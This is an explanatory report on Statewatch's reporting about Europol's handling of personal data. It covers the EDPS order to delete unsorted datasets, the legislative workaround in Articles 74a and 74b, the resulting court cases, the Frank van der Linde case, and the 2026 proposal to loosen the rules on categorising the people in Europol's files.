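# Statewatch's reporting on Europol's data processing and use of artificial intelligence

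## What do Europol, its data protection supervisor and Statewatch each do?

Europol, the European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation, collects and analyses information about serious crime and terrorism for the police forces of EU member states, and passes it between them. It is based in The Hague. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) independently supervises how EU bodies, including Europol, handle personal data. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation in London, has written about Europol since at least 1994, mostly as a critic. Both the EDPS and Statewatch have objected to how Europol treats data on people who may have no link to any crime. Statewatch has also followed Europol's plans to develop machine learning tools, which need training data.

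### An information hub

Europol grew out of the Europol Drugs Unit of the early 1990s. It now works under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016) (the "2016 Regulation"). Its remit covers terrorism, serious crime that affects two or more member states, and crime that harms a common interest under EU policy. Europol's staff cannot stop, detain or arrest anyone. They may attend a house search, for example, and give forensic or technical help, but national police must do the searching. Europol can ask a member state to open an investigation, and the member state can refuse.

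Europol's contribution, then, is information. In *Empowering the police, removing protections*, Statewatch's long study of the agency's legal powers, Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) infer from this that any new power for Europol to handle data also strengthens every police force that works with it.

Most of the data comes from national police. Each member state has a national unit that links its forces to Europol and must supply the information Europol needs, unless doing so would harm essential security interests, an ongoing investigation or someone's safety. EU bodies, non-EU countries, international organisations and private companies can also send data, and Europol may collect it from the public internet. A large share comes from outside the EU. Kilpatrick and Jones report that in March 2020 member states accounted for 782,918 entries in Europol's main reference database and third parties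 for 731,885. A 2021 Europol presentation mentioned daily feeds from the FBI.

Three systems do most of the visible work:

- The Europol Information System is that reference database. A police officer can search it to see whether a suspect, a telephone number or a vehicle has come up in another country's case. When a force adds an entry, the system compares it with everything already there and with whatever arrives later, as Europol (2013) explained in a leaflet for police users.
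- The Europol Analysis System holds the material that Europol's own analysts work on. They work in "analysis projects", each with a subject: Cola deals with cocaine, and Dolphin with terrorist and other violent extremist groups.
- SIENA, the Secure Information Exchange Network Application, carries messages between national forces, Europol and outside partners. Europol (2025) puts the number of connected authorities above 3,000, from more than 70 countries and international entities.

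Kilpatrick and Jones use figures from Europol and the European Commission to show how quickly Europol's data processing has grown. They correctly report that the number of objects in the Information System, meaning single records of a person or a thing, rose 280% between 2016 and 2021, and that searches rose 753%.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the Information System | 395,357 | 1,453,186 | 1,502,499 | +280% |
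| Persons among those objects | 103,796 | 241,795 | no figure | +133% (to 2019) |
| Searches of the Information System | 1,436,838 | 5,356,135 | 12,256,546 | +753% |
| SIENA messages | 869,858 | 1,242,403 | 1,542,606 | +77% |

The middle column shows that nearly all the growth in objects came before the end of 2019. Over the next two years, the number of objects rose by about 3%, while searches more than doubled. Kilpatrick and Jones attribute the rise in searches largely to easier access, especially through an interface called QUEST that lets individual officers query Europol's data without going through their national unit. They also describe SIENA traffic as "almost doubling", which somewhat overstates a 77% rise. In 2019, only about one in six objects was a person.

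A bigger problem is that these numbers leave out most of Europol's data. Computer Weekly's *They protect the law while breaking it* reports that by 2019 a separate environment, the Computer Forensic Network, held at least two petabytes, almost 420 times the size of Europol's main database for non-forensic work. The investigative outlet Solomon (2026) cites an internal report from February 2019 in which Europol's data protection officer put the network's share of operational data at 99%. Counts of objects in the Information System show how much police use Europol, but they are a poor guide to how many people it holds data on.

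*Europol support to fight migrant smuggling* (2021), a report by the European Court of Auditors, found that national partners valued the agency's help, but that Europol sometimes made only limited use of the European data sources available to it. The auditors wanted Europol to use all of these sources, whereas others think its problem is too much data.

### The Annex II categories

Annex II of the 2016 Regulation lists the kinds of people whose data Europol may normally process. For cross-checking, which means searching for links between records, Europol may process data on people suspected or convicted of an offence within its remit. It may also process data on people who police have "factual indications or reasonable grounds" to believe will commit such an offence, whom Kilpatrick and Jones call "likely criminals". For analysis, the list also includes witnesses, victims, informants, and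 the contacts and associates of suspects.

These categories protect people by limiting what Europol may store about them. Europol may record a suspect's aliases, bank accounts, lifestyle, movements, drug abuse and the places they frequent. It may record a victim's or witness's name, physical description, identity documents and role in the case, but it needs a reason to store more. It may keep only the type and nature of the link for the contacts of a suspect's contact. If analysts learn that a person belongs in a different category, they have to delete whatever the new category does not allow.

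Someone who fits no category should not normally be in the files, so Europol has to check which category each person in a dataset belongs to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) amended the rules to allow an exception for data that a country supplies for a specific investigation. In January 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to delete older data unless it completed the category check within a year.

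The weak point is that national police usually decide which category a person belongs in. Annex II defines suspects and likely criminals by reference to national law, and the force that sends the data chooses the category. Under Europol's handling codes, each item gets a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the accuracy of the information. But a report that someone attended a protest can get good grades even if the police were wrong to label that person a terrorist suspect.

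### Frank van der Linde

The best-documented example is that of Frank van der Linde, a Dutch activist who campaigns against racism and for migrants and homeless people. In 2018 the Dutch police listed him as an extreme left-wing activist in a database on terrorism, extremism and radicalisation. The same year they sent his data to Europol through SIENA. Heise's *38C3* reports that the police chose "terrorism" from the system's menu of crime types and addressed the message to analysis project Dolphin.

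In a letter of January 2023, the police told van der Linde that they had picked terrorism because "there was no more suitable option in the system", and that the choice did not mean he had links to terrorism. The system had no option for protest because protest is outside Europol's remit, so the lack of a suitable option was a reason not to send the file. Interpol received the record because of the terrorism category, judged it irrelevant and deleted it. The Dutch authorities also notified the German federal police.

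Van der Linde asked Europol in 2019 what data it held on him. In June 2020 the agency replied that there were no data "to which you are entitled to have access". This did not rule out that it held data on him. He complained to the EDPS, which decided in September 2022 that Europol had not shown that it needed to refuse him access. According to Statewatch's *Europol told to hand over personal data to Dutch activist* (2022), Europol first told the EDPS that it had deleted the data. EDPS staff saw the file only after two Europol officers brought it to Brussels on a secure laptop.

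That article is a press release from van der Linde, his legal adviser Romain Lanneau and the campaign group Fair Trials, so it gives one side's account. It presents the deletion as Europol's attempt to avoid answering the request. Its notes give a slightly different sequence, in which the Dutch counter-terrorism unit asked Europol "whether the deletion could be a solution to the problem". *Rather delete than comply*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, also describes the Dutch suggesting deletion and Europol acting on the suggestion. It adds that the Dutch had earlier withdrawn the transfer and failed to inform Europol properly. The episode reflects badly on Europol, but the original error and the idea of deleting the evidence both came from the Netherlands.

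He won the decision but did not get the file. The EDPS suspended its order until a court in Amsterdam rules on what the Dutch police must release. Digital Freedom Fund, which helps pay for the litigation, relays his side's complaint in *Surveillance and hidden data sharing by Europol* that each institution uses the other as an excuse: Europol refused access because the Dutch police objected, and in 2024 the Dutch police refused because Europol objected.

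Van der Linde demanded compensation in June 2025, and his lawyers have since taken the claim to the EU's General Court, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Europol charged by activist for violating fundamental rights*. The court has rejected two other damages claims against Europol and Eurojust, its sister agency for prosecutors, Courthouse News Service reported in *EU coordination falls short of control*. Those claimants sought to hold the agencies responsible for national drug prosecutions, whereas Van der Linde's complaint is about what Europol did with his own file, so the rulings do not necessarily settle his case.

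Kilpatrick and Jones suspect that his case is "only the tip of the iceberg". They may be right, but nobody outside the police can count such cases. EDRi's *How to request access to your personal data stored by Europol* quotes Europol's 2023 terrorism report, which attributed part of the year-to-year change in attack numbers to countries' shifting choices about whether to label left-wing incidents terrorist or extremist. This gives the suspicion some indirect support, because if national police disagree about incidents, they probably disagree about people as well.

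### Who supervises Europol

A Management Board governs Europol, with one representative from each participating member state and one from the European Commission. The member states, which send Europol most of its data, therefore also hold most of the votes.

The EDPS supervises Europol from outside. It can inspect any personal data Europol holds, admonish the agency, order it to erase data, ban a processing operation or go to the EU's Court of Justice. Since 2022 it has also been able to fine Europol for disobeying certain orders. Europol must ask the EDPS for an opinion before it starts certain risky kinds of processing, known as prior consultation.

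The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group provides political oversight of Europol. It consists of up to four members from each national parliament and up to 16 from the European Parliament, and it meets twice a year. It can summon Europol's executive director, and the EDPS must appear before it at least once a year. Its conclusions do not bind Europol. It comes closest to having leverage over the agency's multiannual work programme, because the Management Board must justify ignoring the group's views on it.

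### Statewatch and its methods

Statewatch says its purpose is to supply critical research and reporting to people who campaign for or debate civil liberties, human rights and democracy. It is a registered UK charity and asks readers for donations, from £1 a month. The 2022 report lists the campaign group Privacy International as a supporter of the project behind it, without giving a sum. Jane Kilpatrick and Chris Jones wrote that report and researched it with Yasha Maccanico and Romain Lanneau, who also advised van der Linde. Statewatch also takes part in the politics it covers. In 2020 it responded to the Commission's consultation on Europol's powers by calling for a thorough evaluation of how the agency and national police work.

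None of this makes Statewatch's findings wrong, and readers can trace how it reached them. One of its methods is to publish papers that governments circulate among themselves while they negotiate a law. In January 2022 it reported on a paper from France, which then chaired the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The European Parliament wanted Europol to have a fundamental rights officer. In the paper, France advised the other governments to accept, but to insist that Europol's executive director propose the candidate, which would distinguish the post from that of the more independent data protection officer. The final law has that rule, but its text alone would not have shown that governments intended the difference.

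Statewatch also reads legislation closely. Kilpatrick and Jones go through the amended Regulation article by article, with footnotes to each provision and a table comparing Europol's tasks in 2016 and 2022. With three partner groups, Statewatch has also written a guide for people who want to ask Europol for their own data. Statewatch's *Scrutinising European police surveillance of activists* presents the guide as a way to learn how much data the agency holds on political activists.

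Statewatch also requests documents. In mid-May 2023 it asked Europol for every decision its Management Board had adopted since 1 June 2022, the month the new powers took effect. Six weeks later it received 12. Several concerned office matters, such as hybrid working, home leave and traineeships. Four set the conditions for processing personal data on potentially very large numbers of people.

The Board had first adopted those four on 28 June 2022 without consulting the EDPS, which objected. In a letter that September on the Board's behalf, Bonet (2022) defended the original procedure but agreed to consult the EDPS on new drafts "in order to avert legal proceedings". Europol gave Statewatch the final versions but withheld the earlier ones because, it said, they would reveal internal deliberations. Outsiders therefore cannot see what the EDPS's intervention changed.

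Europol keeps a public register of documents. It promised to improve the register in December 2020, during a European Ombudsman inquiry that followed a complaint from Statewatch. Statewatch found that Europol had added one Management Board decision by the time of the 2023 request.

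## Why was Europol ordered to delete data, and what came of the order?

The case began with a report from Europol about itself. On 1 April 2019 Catherine De Bolle, then its executive director, told the EDPS that the agency had serious trouble keeping to the 2016 Regulation, and the EDPS opened an inquiry the same month. (One Statewatch article from late 2022 has the inquiry starting in 2021, which is two years too late.)

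### The inquiry and the order

National police had been sending Europol datasets so large that nobody could immediately tell who was in them, or which of those people fitted an Annex II category. Europol kept such datasets unsorted for long periods, sometimes years (EDPS, 2022). Police elsewhere in the EU could wrongly link people in these files to a crime.

The EDPS admonished Europol on 17 September 2020. At its request, Europol moved the unsorted datasets into a separate, secure environment, so that analysts were less likely to use them or pass them on. Europol also drew up an action plan, but set no deadline for finishing the sorting or deleting what was left. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025* (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2025), which advised the EU's Court of Justice in a later case, quotes the EDPS's finding that the plan did not address the infringement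 because it provided for "continuous storage" of unsorted datasets.

In December 2020, three months after the admonishment, the Commission proposed a law to widen Europol's powers, including those over large datasets. Europol asked the EDPS to delay its decision until the new rules applied, according to Statewatch's *EU*, a news item that appeared within days of the order's publication. The EDPS issued its decision without waiting.

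The EDPS's order of 3 January 2022 set two deadlines. For any dataset that arrived from 4 January onwards, Europol had six months from receipt to sort the people in it into categories. It had twelve months for datasets it already held, because the EDPS accepted that the backlog would take time to clear. Europol had to erase whatever it had not sorted by the relevant deadline, and to report on its progress every three months for a year.

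The six-month limit was the EDPS's own interpretation, because the 2016 Regulation set no retention period for this kind of sorting. The EDPS took the figure from Article 18(6), which gives Europol up to six months to decide whether incoming data are relevant to its work. The analogy is reasonable, and much easier to defend than having no limit. A court might have preferred a different period, and Europol was free to challenge the limit in court.

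The EDPS did not state the volume of data in its questions and answers. The usual figure, at least four petabytes, comes from a Guardian investigation that cited internal documents. Headlines such as The Verge's *Europol ordered to delete petabytes of data not clearly linked to crime* slightly overstated the order, since Europol had to delete only the data it failed to sort in time.

Europol replied that the order would hurt its ability to analyse large datasets for national police, whose investigations often last longer than six months. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, argued that police need time and tools to analyse data they receive lawfully. The EDPS thought six months was enough for Europol to extract anything critical. The deadline applied only to sorting, and Europol could keep data on suspects and their contacts afterwards, so an investigation could run past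 six months without losing that data. The objection still has some force where a person's link to a crime emerges late in a case.

### Articles 74a and 74b

Member states moved quickly. By 19 January 2022, sixteen days after the order, their delegations were discussing a French proposal to add a new Article 74a to the pending law. Anyone who read Statewatch's *Europol*, a news item on the French negotiating paper, could see the draft in full. It dealt with data that Europol already held on people outside the Annex II categories. Europol could go on processing such data from a member state, the European Public Prosecutor's Office or Eurojust on three conditions:

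1. Within three months of the new law taking effect, the sender told Europol that it was legally authorised to process the data in the ongoing criminal investigation for which it had first asked for help.
2. Within the same three months, the sender asked Europol to support that investigation.
3. Europol concluded that it could not support the investigation without the data, and recorded its assessment.

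Europol had to send that assessment to the EDPS only once it stopped supporting the investigation.

Non-EU countries could use the same route if they had acquired the data lawfully in their own criminal investigation and supplied it for an investigation that Europol was supporting in a member state. Europol also had to check that the amount of data was not "manifestly disproportionate". Separately, a member state could ask Europol to store data purely so that courcould trace where a piece of intelligence came from. Europol would have to store that data separately, and only while the court proceedings lasted.

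The draft therefore covered only some of the data. Data from a closed investigation would not qualify, except for that limited storage, and neither would data that no sender vouched for. The draft's weakness was that it required no independent check beforehand. The sender would confirm its own authority, Europol would decide whether it needed the data, and the EDPS would find out afterwards.

Statewatch called the draft a "workaround" for the EDPS's decision. The French paper supports that description. In it, France wrote that the article would clarify the position of Europol's existing data in the context of that decision, and that France wanted to protect Europol's support for "a series of important ongoing investigations". Campos Sánchez-Bordona later quoted the paper in his opinion. Statewatch had less basis for saying that the senders had "illegally provided" the data, because the EDPS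 had ruled on how Europol kept it and does not supervise national police.

The Parliament and the Council adopted the 2022 amendments, including Articles 74a and 74b, on 8 June. Article 74b gives Europol more time to sort the data it already held, up to 18 months from receipt, or up to three years if the EDPS agrees. Both articles took effect on 28 June, shortly before the first six-month deadline under the EDPS's order, which would have fallen on 4 July.

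The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, whom Statewatch quotes from The Guardian, had called the new legislation "an effort to game the system" and said that new rules cannot make earlier illegal conduct legal. She is right about the earlier conduct, but the new articles changed what Europol could do from then on, which probably mattered more for the people in the files.

In July the EDPS asked Europol whether it still considered itself bound by the order. Europol answered on 22 August that it was still carrying out certain points of the order, but could not yet comment on what would happen at the January 2023 deadline. It also said it had not applied the new articles to certain datasets because it had deleted those datasets. The order, or the prospect of it, therefore seems to have led Europol to delete some data, although the court's summary of the letter does not include the amount.

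### The Management Board's four decisions

The amended law let the Management Board set detailed conditions for handling these large datasets only "after consulting the EDPS", but the Board made its four decisions of 28 June 2022 without doing so. *Management Board Decisions on the conditions related to the processing* (Wiewiórowski, 2022) gives a dated account of how this happened. It is a letter to the European Parliament from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, who heads the EDPS.

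Europol had shared drafts in April. EDPS staff sent comments on 16 May, labelled them "purely informal advice" and warned that the formal consultation could take place only once the law was in force. They repeated this at a meeting on 7 June, which also revealed that the two sides disagreed about the scope of the main provisions. Three weeks later the Board adopted the decisions, and sent them to the EDPS a week after that.

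Wiewiórowski told the Board on 15 July to repeal them and confirm by 26 August that it had done so, or he would go to court. On 19 July he referred the matter to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission under a power the EDPS had never used before.

The Board's chairman, Jérôme Bonet, defended the procedure on grounds of legal certainty. The Board had wanted the conditions to apply from the law's first day, which he said was also in the interest of the people whose data Europol held. He had a point, because the legislators had left no gap between publication and entry into force. If consultation could only start on 28 June, Europol would for a while have had new powers without detailed conditions for using them. But the law ruled out the Board's solution, and Europol could have waited before it used the powers. The EDPS had promised a swift reply and had already sent back marked-up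 drafts.

The two sides met on 2 September. Statewatch says Commissioner Johansson attended, whereas Wiewiórowski's letter names the director-general of her department. Statewatch asked the Commission for documents and received a heavily redacted briefing note for Johansson, which may explain the difference. The settlement, which Bonet confirmed on 15 September, meant that no court ruled on what "consulting" requires. Statewatch regretted this with good reason, since the Board still defended its first procedure and might repeat it.

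### The court case over Articles 74a and 74b

One day later, on 16 September 2022, the EDPS sued the Parliament and the Council. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reported that it asked the EU courts to annul both articles because they "seriously undermine legal certainty" and threaten the EDPS's independence. The EDPS worried that if legislators could cancel a supervisor's decisions after the fact, the supervisor might start to anticipate what they want in future decisions.

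The judges did not reach that argument because they decided the case on the question of who may sue. Under the EU treaties, member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law. The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions can do so to protect their own prerogatives. Everyone else must generally show that the law concerns them directly and individually.

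On 6 September 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two courts involved, declared the action inadmissible in case T-578/22. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), the judges treated the EDPS like any other legal person and found that the new articles did not directly concern it. The articles changed the law that the EDPS enforces without changing its enforcement powers. The EDPS also could not rely on damage to its order, because an administrative decision cannot bind the legislature. The judges added that the articles left Europol some discretion, so their effect on the EDPS was not automatic.

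The EDPS appealed (case C-698/23 P). Its main argument rested on *Parliament v Council*, a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice let the European Parliament sue to defend its prerogatives, although the treaty then gave Parliament no such right. The EDPS wanted the same exception to defend its independence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Council objected that the EDPS could then challenge any data protection law, and the Commission objected that every EU agency might claim the same exception. The EDPS replied that it wanted to contest only provisions that undermined its independence.

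In May 2025, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advises the Court before it rules, rejected the EDPS's main argument. The treaty's drafters had given the Committee of the Regions a right to sue, although it is not an EU institution either, so he concluded that they had left out the EDPS deliberately. He nevertheless sided with the EDPS, according to Riehle's *AG*, a note for the legal journal eucrim. He must have accepted the EDPS's fallback argument, that the new articles did concern it directly.

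The Court of Justice did not follow him and dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026, according to CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre. The judges pointed out that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate, Baldari (2026) reported the same day in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*.

Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a post for a Swedish digital rights foundation, argues that the Court treated the EDPS's complaint as one about losing powers, when the EDPS was really complaining that the amendment disabled a decision it had already made. He accepts that the Court did not declare the articles lawful or decide whether Europol's continued processing respects fundamental rights.

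His title, which translates as "EU ruling makes the EU's data protection authority meaningless", is too strong. The EDPS keeps all its powers over Europol, but it cannot get a judge to examine a law that overrides one of its orders. The parties that can bring such a case without showing direct concern include the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, all of which helped make this law.

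### The Computer Forensic Network and the "Pressure Cooker"

In May 2026, Solomon, the German outlet Correctiv and Computer Weekly published a joint investigation into the background to De Bolle's 2019 disclosure. It is based partly on documents and partly on interviews with former officials who spoke anonymously.

The documents mostly concern the Computer Forensic Network, the environment that held nearly all of Europol's operational data. Europol set it up in 2012 for a first pass through material too large or too risky for its ordinary systems, such as files that might contain malware. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, national police sent in huge quantities of data, including the phone logs of people who had merely been near the Bataclan concert hall. A project with the US company Palantir to build an alternative collapsed in 2017.

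By February 2019, Europol's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, was warning management that analysts seemed to be using the network for "all possible forms of crime analysis". He feared that the EDPS might ban processing on it, which would nearly shut down Europol's operations. Computer Weekly reported that he had time to review only a selection of analysis projects. He found nearly 25 million records in those projects alone, compared with 1.2 million in the main system for non-forensic work.

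An internal security review soon afterwards listed 32 problems, nine of them severe. There was no password management and no log of what administrators did. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, reviewed the findings for Computer Weekly and agreed with the ratings. He warned that unauthorised changes to data could make it worthless as evidence in court. In late 2023 the EDPS still could not always tell whether someone had accessed or altered particular data. In February 2026 it said it would stop monitoring the network, with 15 of its 150 recommendations still outstanding, some of them about core security.

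Europol says that a policy with rules on access and logging had covered the network since 2012, but this does little to answer a review that found the logs missing. Europol also says it told the EDPS about the necessary improvements in 2019, which is a good answer to any suggestion that it hid the network after that date. The outlets called the network "shadow IT", a term that fits the lack of control better than the secrecy.

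The evidence on the second system, which staff called the "Pressure Cooker", is thinner. Europol says this was just an internal name for its Internet Facing Operational Environment, where staff collect and sift public material from the internet before it enters the agency's operational systems. Leaked emails suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In 2019 the IT department told Europol's online counter-terrorism unit that the environment it was running had been "prepared in emergency mode" and was not the official project of that name. In October 2022 a staff member warned senior officials that the supervisor might soon notice an "irregular situation". The same email, as quoted by Correctiv, which shared the investigation with Computer Weekly, described a network where operational units worked "without proper ICT controls".

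The emails show that an irregular system existed and that IT staff wanted it gone, but not what data it held or that anyone decided to conceal it from the EDPS. Those claims come from the former officials, who describe the system as a place to store and analyse operational data free of EU legal constraints. In Solomon's version of the report it produced with Computer Weekly, one of them says that Frank van der Linde's data went through the Pressure Cooker, and that the EDPS searched only the formal databases when it investigated his case. The EDPS confirms part of the story, saying that nobody told it about the Pressure Cooker during the inquiry that began in 2019. It says it first came across the name in Europol's IT work plan for 2022, as shorthand for a proposed interim system.

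Europol consulted the EDPS in 2025 on a "Quick Response Area" for rapid analysis of internet data. One former official claims this is the Pressure Cooker under a new name. The EDPS warned that it could become "a full-fledged parallel environment" and saw a risk of "fishing expeditions" for data unrelated to an investigation. Europol denies seeking such data and says that identifying risks is a normal part of consulting the supervisor. That is true, but it is odd that the EDPS still had to give this warning after seven years of dispute about a parallel environment.

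Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* reported that some members of the European Parliament wanted to pause Europol's planned expansion. Front-LEX, a migration campaign group, complained to the EDPS in July and asked it to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026).

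The group's co-director, Iftach Cohen, believes that the courts are shielding Europol. Statewatch's *Europol silences critics with expensive private law firm* reports that individuals have brought 11 cases since 2023 and that judges found one admissible. Statewatch presents this as a 9% chance of a hearing, but 11 cases are too few to support that estimate. It is also hard to tell whether the courts are shielding Europol or the claims were weak without knowing why the other ten failed.

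By early November 2026, the EDPS had opened a fact-finding investigation into the Computer Forensic Network and the Pressure Cooker. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that the EDPS has not established any new violation and is examining whether the evidence calls for further action. Europol rejects the allegations and says it is adding safeguards as it moves to a new forensic system.

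## What did the 2022 law allow Europol to do with data, and what would the 2026 proposal change?

Articles 74a and 74b covered data that Europol already held in June 2022. The European Union's 2022 amendments contain two permanent rules for data received since then. Article 18(6a) gives Europol time to work out which Annex II category each person belongs to, and Article 18a lets it analyse data on people who fit none of those categories.

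### Sorting data after they arrive

After the first check for relevance, which can still take six months, Article 18(6a) allows Europol to compare the people in a dataset with everyone in its categorised files, to see who is listed as a suspect, victim or contact. Analysts cannot use the data for anything else at this point, and Europol must keep it "functionally separate" from its other data.

The sorting can take up to 18 months from when Europol establishes that the data fall within its remit. Europol can extend this to three years if it has a good reason, and only has to inform the EDPS. It must then delete the data on anyone who still fits no category. If Europol uses every deadline in full, it can keep an unsorted file for three and a half years, seven times as long as the EDPS allowed for new data in its January 2022 order.

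The legislators reasoned that the way data is categorised can change during an investigation. For example, a phone number that seems irrelevant in March may turn out in October to belong to a suspect. That justifies a limit longer than six months, but it is less clear why Europol would need three years to check names against its own records.

### Investigative data

Article 18a covers data that the police may lawfully process in an ongoing criminal investigation but that include people who fit none of the Annex II categories. Member states, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, Eurojust and some non-EU countries can supply such data. A member state must ask Europol to support a specific investigation, and Europol must conclude that it cannot do the work without processing data about these people. The work is normally operational analysis, in which Europol's analysts study the case itself.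 Europol may use the data for simple cross-checking only in "exceptional and duly justified cases".

Europol may use the data for as long as it supports the investigation, with no limit in months or years, but only for that investigation. Afterwards, the sender can ask Europol to store the data until the court proceedings end, as with the older data. With the sender's agreement, another member state can ask for the same if it has a related case in court. After that, Europol has no ground under Article 18a to keep the data.

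Kilpatrick and Jones wrote in 2022 that investigative data "could cover anyone, anywhere". This fairly describes who can end up in the files, because nothing in Article 18a excludes people for being innocent, unknown to the police or outside the EU. But Europol may take the data only when there is a real investigation, a request for help and a need for the data, and the quote omits these conditions. The same passage does mention the main one, a specific investigation. Their report's summary wrongly includes international organisations among the possible senders, though a later chapter has the right list.

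As under Article 74a, no independent body checks these conditions beforehand, which should worry people more. The EDPS can inspect the files while Europol is still supporting the investigation, but it would have to know which ones to look at.

Another gap is that Europol has to check whether the amount of data is disproportionate only when a non-EU country sends it, not when a member state does. The preamble merely asks member states to consider the scale and complexity of the processing.

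### Data from companies and non-EU countries

The 2022 amendments also let companies send personal data directly to Europol, mainly so that it can work out which countries should investigate. Europol forwards the data to those countries and must then erase its copy, unless one of them resubmits the data as its own within four months. If information is missing, Europol can ask a member state to obtain it from a company under national law. Separate rules let Europol exchange data with companies to stop the spread of child sexual abuse material or footage from a terrorist attack.

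The 2022 law also made it easier for Europol to exchange data with non-EU countries. Europol's Management Board can authorise transfers to a country that has no data protection agreement with the EU, if Europol concludes that the country has adequate safeguards. Such a country can also send investigative data to Europol. Europol must delete any data that the country's police collected "in obvious violation of fundamental rights", but Kilpatrick and Jones call the enforcement of this rule "a mystery". Their criticism is fair, because Europol will often have no way of knowing how a foreign police force got the data.

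### Prior consultation and the EDPS's powers

Under the European Union's 2016 Regulation, Europol had to consult the EDPS before starting any new type of processing that involved sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, or that posed "specific risks" to people's rights. The EDPS had two months to reply and could pause this deadline while it waited for more information. If it had not replied after four months, the law treated its silence as approval.

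Since 2022 the threshold for consulting the EDPS has been "high risk", and Europol has to consult it about an individual operational activity, such as a new analysis project, only if the activity involves a new and high-risk type of processing. The EDPS has six weeks to respond, plus a month for complicated cases, and can no longer pause the deadline. That last change probably matters most, because if Europol submits an incomplete file and is slow to answer questions, the EDPS now has less time for its review, and Europol can start once the deadline passes.

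Europol is also the first to assess how risky its plans are. Kilpatrick and Jones report that the EDPS has complained of "recurrent issues" with Europol's method.

In urgent cases, Europol can start processing as soon as it has sent its request. This exception is harder to use than Kilpatrick and Jones suggest. The processing must be of substantial significance for Europol's work, and particularly urgent and necessary to fight an immediate threat of crime or to protect someone's vital interests. Europol must tell the EDPS before it starts, its data protection officer must oversee the processing, and it must adjust the processing when it receives the EDPS's advice. The preamble describes a narrower exception that requires both an immediate threat and vital interests at stake, but the article requires only one of them.

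In return, the EDPS gained three powers:

- It can order Europol to bring its processing into line with the law, in a particular way and by a particular date.
- It can suspend the flow of data from Europol to a recipient in a member state, a non-EU country or an international organisation.
- It can fine Europol for disobeying these and certain other orders, including orders to erase data. It cannot fine Europol for the original breach.

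Kilpatrick and Jones conclude that the 2022 amendments "substantially limited" external oversight. Their summary of key points is one-sided because it covers the weaker consultation rules but leaves out the EDPS's new powers. Still, the EDPS lost influence over new systems before they start and gained better ways to punish disobedience afterwards. This probably left it worse off, because it has had trouble finding out which systems Europol runs.

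### Looser categorisation

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the 2016 Regulation. Its Article 32 would make today's exception close to the normal rule. Europol could process data on people outside the Annex II categories wherever this was "relevant and necessary" for one of its general purposes, which include cross-checking, analysis and exchanging information. The proposal would remove the required link to a specific investigation and the 18-month and three-year limits on sorting data.

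Some safeguards would remain. Europol would have to inform its data protection officer, delete the data as soon as they had served their purpose, and keep them apart from other data "where applicable and as far as possible". It would still have six months to decide whether incoming data were relevant.

The Commission argues that nobody can sort a large dataset without analysing it first. Most datasets Europol receives are unstructured. A seized phone, for example, contains messages, photographs and numbers, but no labels showing who is a suspect. To work out who is, an analyst has to see who talks to whom and compare the result with other cases, and the answer may still change when a new lead comes in. The Commission calls the present rules "a key operational bottleneck" and wants Europol to follow the general data protection law for EU bodies. That law requires a clear distinction between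 categories of people only "where applicable and as far as possible".

This is a convincing argument against making Europol sort all data on arrival, but the 2022 amendments already dealt with that problem. They let Europol compare data before sorting it and analyse it fully for a specific investigation. They also contain the wording "where applicable and as far as possible", alongside a stricter rule that Europol may normally process only the listed categories. "Alignment" therefore mostly means dropping the stricter rule. Kilpatrick and Jones give a reason for Europol to have such a rule when they quote the EDPS's warning that sharing data with a European police body "significantly magnifies the potential impact and risks" for the people concerned.

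To justify going further, the Commission needs to show that the 2022 rules do not work, but its evidence is mixed. Its review found that Europol had put nearly all the new data powers into practice and that these had strengthened cross-border investigations, but that complex data protection procedures slowed their use. It also found no evidence of harm to fundamental rights, which the Commission credits to "the safeguards in place". The Commission nevertheless proposes to loosen those safeguards, which is odd, although it would also add more detailed rules on access, logging and the separation of systems.

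The Commission is also inconsistent about how much would change. In its explanatory memorandum, it stresses that the proposal adds no new categories of data or purposes for processing, but elsewhere in the same document it calls the new approach to categorisation "a fundamental shift".

### One seized server under three sets of rules

Suppose Belgian police seize a server holding 10,000 contacts from a drug trafficking gang. About 300 are traffickers, customers or people who know something useful about the gang. The other 9,700 include a dentist who once treated one of its members.

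Under the 2016 Regulation, Europol could not keep the dentist's data. Annex II treats someone as a contact only if there is good reason to think that they can provide relevant information about a suspect, and being in a trafficker's address book was not enough. If the Belgian police sent the whole server anyway, Europol had to pick out the 300 and delete the rest. From January 2022, it had to do this within the six months set by the EDPS.

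Under the 2022 rules, Europol's use of the dentist's data depends on what the Belgian police ask for. If they send the server's data without asking for help with a particular case, Europol can compare her number with its records. It finds no match and has to delete her data within three and a half years.

If they ask Europol to help map the gang, its analysts may decide they need the full contact list to see who works with whom. Europol then keeps the dentist's data for as long as it supports the investigation, say five years. If Belgium asks, Europol can store her data for another three years while the trial and appeals run. Throughout those eight years, Europol may not use her number to help with an unrelated burglary in Spain.

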